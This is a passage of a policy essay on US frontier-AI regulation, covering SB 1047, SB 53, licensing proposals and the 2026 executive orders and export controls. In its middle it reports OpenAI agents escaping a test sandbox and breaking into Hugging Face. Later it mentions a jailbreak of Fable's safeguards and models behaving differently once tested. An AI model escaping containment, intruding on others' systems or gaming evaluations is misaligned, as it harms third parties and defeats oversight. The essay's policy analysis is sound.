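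Chilson also predicted that the bill would cost tens of millions of dollars in compliance and delay frontier models by "probably" three to six months while companies did the paperwork. He showed no calculation. Mowshowitz expected a small delay at first, and argued that a catastrophe would slow AI much more, partly because legislators would respond with a harsher law. On cost, he cited a prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of an audit being available for under $500,000, but few people had traded in that market, and audits were only part of the expense.

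### The veto and the narrower laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. These stated reasons had little to do with overzealous prosecutors. A working group he convened then produced a report that informed SB 53, which he signed a year later.

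SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It leaves out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) do not take effect until January 2027. The approach has attracted some support from the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

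SB 53 soon failed in a way one would not have predicted from Chilson's two scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that a state official confirmed at a hearing that the break-in did not meet the threshold, and that a legislator said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is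 plausible because SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

Companies can gain as much from a statute's weak wording as prosecutors can from strong wording. Chilson's list of possible abusers includes a company that uses the law against a competitor and an auditor who wants to please a client, but he worked through only the two cases in which officials go too far. A red team playing a developer with something embarrassing to hide would have looked for exemptions in SB 53, and would probably have found the one for evaluations. It would also have asked who benefited from the drafting. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

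Lobbying for stronger rules deserves the same suspicion. OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but after the break-in it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes the head of an AI control company, who said the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals and might also be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That fits Mowshowitz's view that accidents slow AI down, but SB 53 requires too little of developers to be a test of Chilson's forecast of a three- to six-month delay.

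Chilson's forecast about prosecutors was more accurate. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Florida's attorney general had already sued the company in June over harms from ChatGPT, and advertised the case as "first-in-the-nation". Public choice theory would predict cases like these, with a famous defendant, a serious incident and plenty of publicity.

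But Bonta did not need SB 1047 to sue. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that his suit relies on public nuisance law and on California's general ban on unfair business practices, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. These are the kind of general laws Chilson wants governments to apply to AI, and their wording is at least as open to interpretation as "reasonable care". Relying on them spares developers the advance filings but leaves prosecutors with the same incentives.

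OpenAI is also a less sympathetic defendant than Anthropomorphic because its own agents did the damage during its own test. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, 27 of which it had publicly disclosed. If that is true, the prosecutor does not have to rely on hindsight alone.

A better reporting rule could have made both kinds of abuse harder. SB 53 could have required developers to report every case in which a model enters another organization's computers without permission, even during a test. OpenAI would then have had to tell the state about the Hugging Face incident, and a prosecutor could not have stretched the rule to cover a failed software update.

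## The case against licensing frontier models

Licensing would go further than anything in SB 1047, because nobody could train or release a model until a government body approved it. Senators discussed licensing and a new federal agency to run it at a hearing in May 2023, and witnesses including Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed at least part of the idea. Adam Thierer and Chilson replied in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), an essay for the Federalist Society.

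Their case was mostly about the agency. They argued that a specialized agency makes sense when a problem needs scarce knowledge that belongs in one place. AI has a common technical core, but judging its risks in policing takes different expertise from judging them in music, and dozens of agencies already have that expertise. A body in charge of every use of AI would become "a shadow legislator". The largest companies could also capture it easily, since a regulator and the established firms in its industry share an interest in avoiding disruption. Developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them.

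The argument about expertise is strong against a regulator for all of AI, but weaker against one that licenses only a few frontier models. Testing whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen takes specialized expertise that a transport regulator doesn't have. The government has since gathered some of that expertise in CAISI, which tests models before release under agreements with their developers.

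### Deaths from delay

Chilson and Thierer returned to the subject in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), this time arguing that caution itself kills people. They were answering Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who had said the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they had been "proven safe," "just like an FDA drug."

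Their main example is the beta blocker, a common treatment for high blood pressure. They say the FDA first approved propranolol, one of these drugs, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that this and related delays cost thousands of lives a year, and that FDA delays in general cost tens of thousands per decade. These numbers are rough, since a few thousand deaths a year adds up to tens of thousands per decade, and one family of drugs would then account for most of the general total. But the argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. Someone who is dying has good reason to accept an unproven drug, and in 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA to demand experimental AIDS treatments.

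Officials' incentives make such delays likely. When the FDA approves a drug that harms people, its responsibility is easy to see, but when it delays a drug that would have saved people, hardly anyone connects their deaths with the delay. Chilson and Thierer call these unnoticed deaths an "invisible graveyard". The agency therefore has reason to demand more proof than patients would want.

The other two arguments concern competition and speech. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, and waiting for approval would also delay launches, which large firms can survive but startups often can't. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replies that many of the rules his company supports exempt smaller firms or less capable models. Those exemptions answer much of the objection, but not for open-weight developers who reach the frontier with little revenue.

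Chilson and Thierer also suspect that requiring approval would be a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts are very hostile to prior restraints but don't forbid them entirely, and it is unclear how far courts would treat a model as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a licensing system needs a quick decision and prompt court review. A licensing law for AI would probably need at least those protections.

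### What a review would cost

Chilson and Thierer point out that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. This comparison exaggerates the problem because the drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, including laboratory work that a company would do without any regulator.

A review of fixed length is easier to judge. In May 2026, the Trump administration drafted an executive order with a voluntary 90-day window for government access to models before release. If a model has a useful life of 12 months, 90 days is about a quarter of it and 30 days about a twelfth. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, also report Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a government that reviewed every model would have about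 six reviews open at once with a 90-day window, or about two with a 30-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the staff for the longer window, but they consider its drawbacks worth accepting because of the threat to cybersecurity.

People keep using the old model during a review, so a review that takes up a quarter of the new model's life loses them only the improvement for that time, which is less than a quarter of the new model's value. If every model waits 90 days, the public stays 90 days behind where it would have been, and the gap doesn't grow unless developers also put off work on the next model. A review adds less delay if it overlaps with testing that the developer would do anyway.

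### Where approval fits and where it doesn't

*An FDA for AI?*, by the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024), is the most careful study of the comparison with the FDA. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company that needs permission will test more than it otherwise would, and it has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator because it will need approval for its next product too.

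The tests also produce knowledge about the drug, some of which reaches doctors and patients through its label. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats this as one of the main lessons for AI. Chilson and Thierer leave it out and describe approval mostly as a source of delay.

But Carpenter and Ezell also find that approval works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI only partly meets:

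| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule stays the same | Further training or added tools can change a model's risks |
| Known developers | Companies register a drug before testing it on people | There are few leading developers, but cheaper training could add many |
| Measurable risks | Researchers have long experience with harms such as liver damage | Nobody can list every harm, and testers look for the ones they can imagine |
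| Tests that regulators can see | Regulators follow the trials | Developers keep much of their testing private |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need data centers, whose owners can notice them |

Approval at release may also come too late, because thieves can steal a model's weights before then, whereas a failed drug can sit safely on a shelf. And a model may learn to behave well in tests and differently afterward. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval, since better tests and a more settled industry could make it workable. In an earlier draft, Carpenter (2024) allowed that critics such as Thierer and Chilson "may have it right". But most of these problems would also weaken the voluntary testing that Chilson and Thierer support, because a test can miss the same danger whether or not the law requires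 the test.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that San Francisco has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants, and that people generally support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. These examples show that a regulated industry can thrive, but they don't show much about the effects of approving each product. A health inspector doesn't approve every new dish, and American carmakers certify their own cars. Aviation is a closer comparison, because the government must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. But airlines keep an airliner for decades, so a long review takes up much less of its useful life than it would of a model's.

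Requiring approval before release is worthwhile when the expected harm it averts exceeds the benefits it delays. Suppose a new model would be worth $100 billion a year more to the public than the old one. A 30-day review would then cost about $8 billion and a 90-day review about $25 billion. If either review lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand, the 30-day review would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than about $8 trillion, and the 90-day review only if it would cost more than about $25 trillion. An engineered pandemic might do enough damage to justify either review, but a hacking campaign that did $50 billion in damage would not.

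The two sides can agree on the method and still disagree about licensing, mainly because they differ on how bad the worst harms could be. Chilson and Thierer rightly insist that a safety review should count the benefits it delays. But they don't estimate the harm it might prevent, and whether licensing is justified depends on that harm as much as on the delay, especially if the harm would be irreversible. Supporters of licensing, in turn, need to show that the tests would find the danger.

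### The test of 2026

The White House soon softened Hassett's remark, with chief of staff Susie Wiles promising that Trump would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". In May it invited company leaders to watch Trump sign the order with the 90-day window, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin. Sacks had called the president that morning. Officials may escape blame for delaying a drug, but delays to AI face opponents with direct access to the president.

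Trump signed a narrower order on June 2. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, the order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and shortened the voluntary window to 30 days. It also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized mandatory licensing.

Chilson gave the order qualified approval. He welcomed the shorter window and the rejection of licensing, and thought the order might improve on the informal dealings it replaced. But he noticed that it set no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model was covered, or to advise on which trusted partners could have the model next. Officials could use those gaps to favor some companies over others. This was legislative red teaming applied to an executive order. A larger gap appeared within ten days.

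On June 12 the government used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers, against two Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was available to a select group. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, and was open to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched the models off for everyone. (Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, an opinion article, dates the action to June 21, but the newspaper's own news report, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, agrees with Anthropic on June 12.)

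The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that someone had gotten around Fable's safeguards, mostly by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government had published nothing that would let an outsider check.

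The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models before release to look for weaknesses. Anthropic also added a safeguard that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

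### Worse than an FDA

Fable was offline for 19 days, less than a 30-day review would have taken. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026), published two days after the directive, Chilson and Thierer nevertheless called the episode worse than an FDA because nobody could have seen it coming. They compared it to the FDA telling everyone to stop drinking milk without giving a reason. A drug company knows roughly what evidence it needs and can plan around the wait, but an AI company that doesn't know what will trigger an order may hold back good models, and every model has flaws that somebody could cite against it.

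They also warned that once the government had blocked one model, Anthropic would offer formal licensing as the reasonable alternative. But Anthropic's support for stricter rules predated the directive. Two days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported Amodei's view that the June 2 order should go further and make testing mandatory for several kinds of risk. Still, after the controls ended, the company did say it hoped its collaboration with the government would become the basis for industry-wide rules.

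Several observers with very different politics think licensing already exists in practice. Mowshowitz said as soon as the June 2 order came out that it amounted to licensing, because no leading developer would dare refuse a "voluntary" review. He still preferred the order to nothing, but added that anyone who read it as suspiciously as opponents had read SB 1047 would be horrified by the power it gave the president. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) is more skeptical of the order and reaches the same conclusion about licensing.

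The best evidence is what happened to OpenAI. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on June 26 the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that the administration approved a broad launch by July 8. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the action against Anthropic, and a company that waits for permission out of fear is in much the same position as one that needs a license. The Center, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that the president can now decide in secret who gets a model, and could in theory give one political party access before an election and refuse the other.

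### Asking Congress for a statute

Chilson and Thierer asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian authorities in charge. They wanted civilian control because they feared that the government was starting to treat AI as a weapon. Chilson (2026) cited the essay in written testimony to a House committee on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls.

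This is a real change from 2023, when they told policymakers to study AI one application at a time, because a law on frontier model safety would cover the models themselves. But the reason for the change fits Chilson's theory. Hayek thought emergent order rests on general rules, and an unexplained order against one company is about as far from a general rule as regulation can get. A statute can also bind officials by specifying what evidence they need, how long they may take and which court can overrule them. Because Chilson distrusts officials, he has more reason to want those limits than someone who trusts officials does.

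Chilson and Thierer's request does not address the hardest question, whether officials should ever be able to block a model. Anthropic says they should, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Otherwise, the company's request is nearly the same as theirs. A statute could grant this power without creating a licensing system. Licensing keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas a blocking power lets it go on sale unless officials object and can defend their decision in court, so most models would face no delay. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Chilson could accept that and still oppose licensing, but a blocking power works only if officials learn about the danger in time.

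On July 23, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced another option, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their earlier draft. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the government would license independent organizations to judge whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. The law itself would not set detailed technical standards. This approach fits Chilson's theory, but his 2023 warnings about capture and outdated audits still apply. Chilson does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill, which the House referred to two committees.
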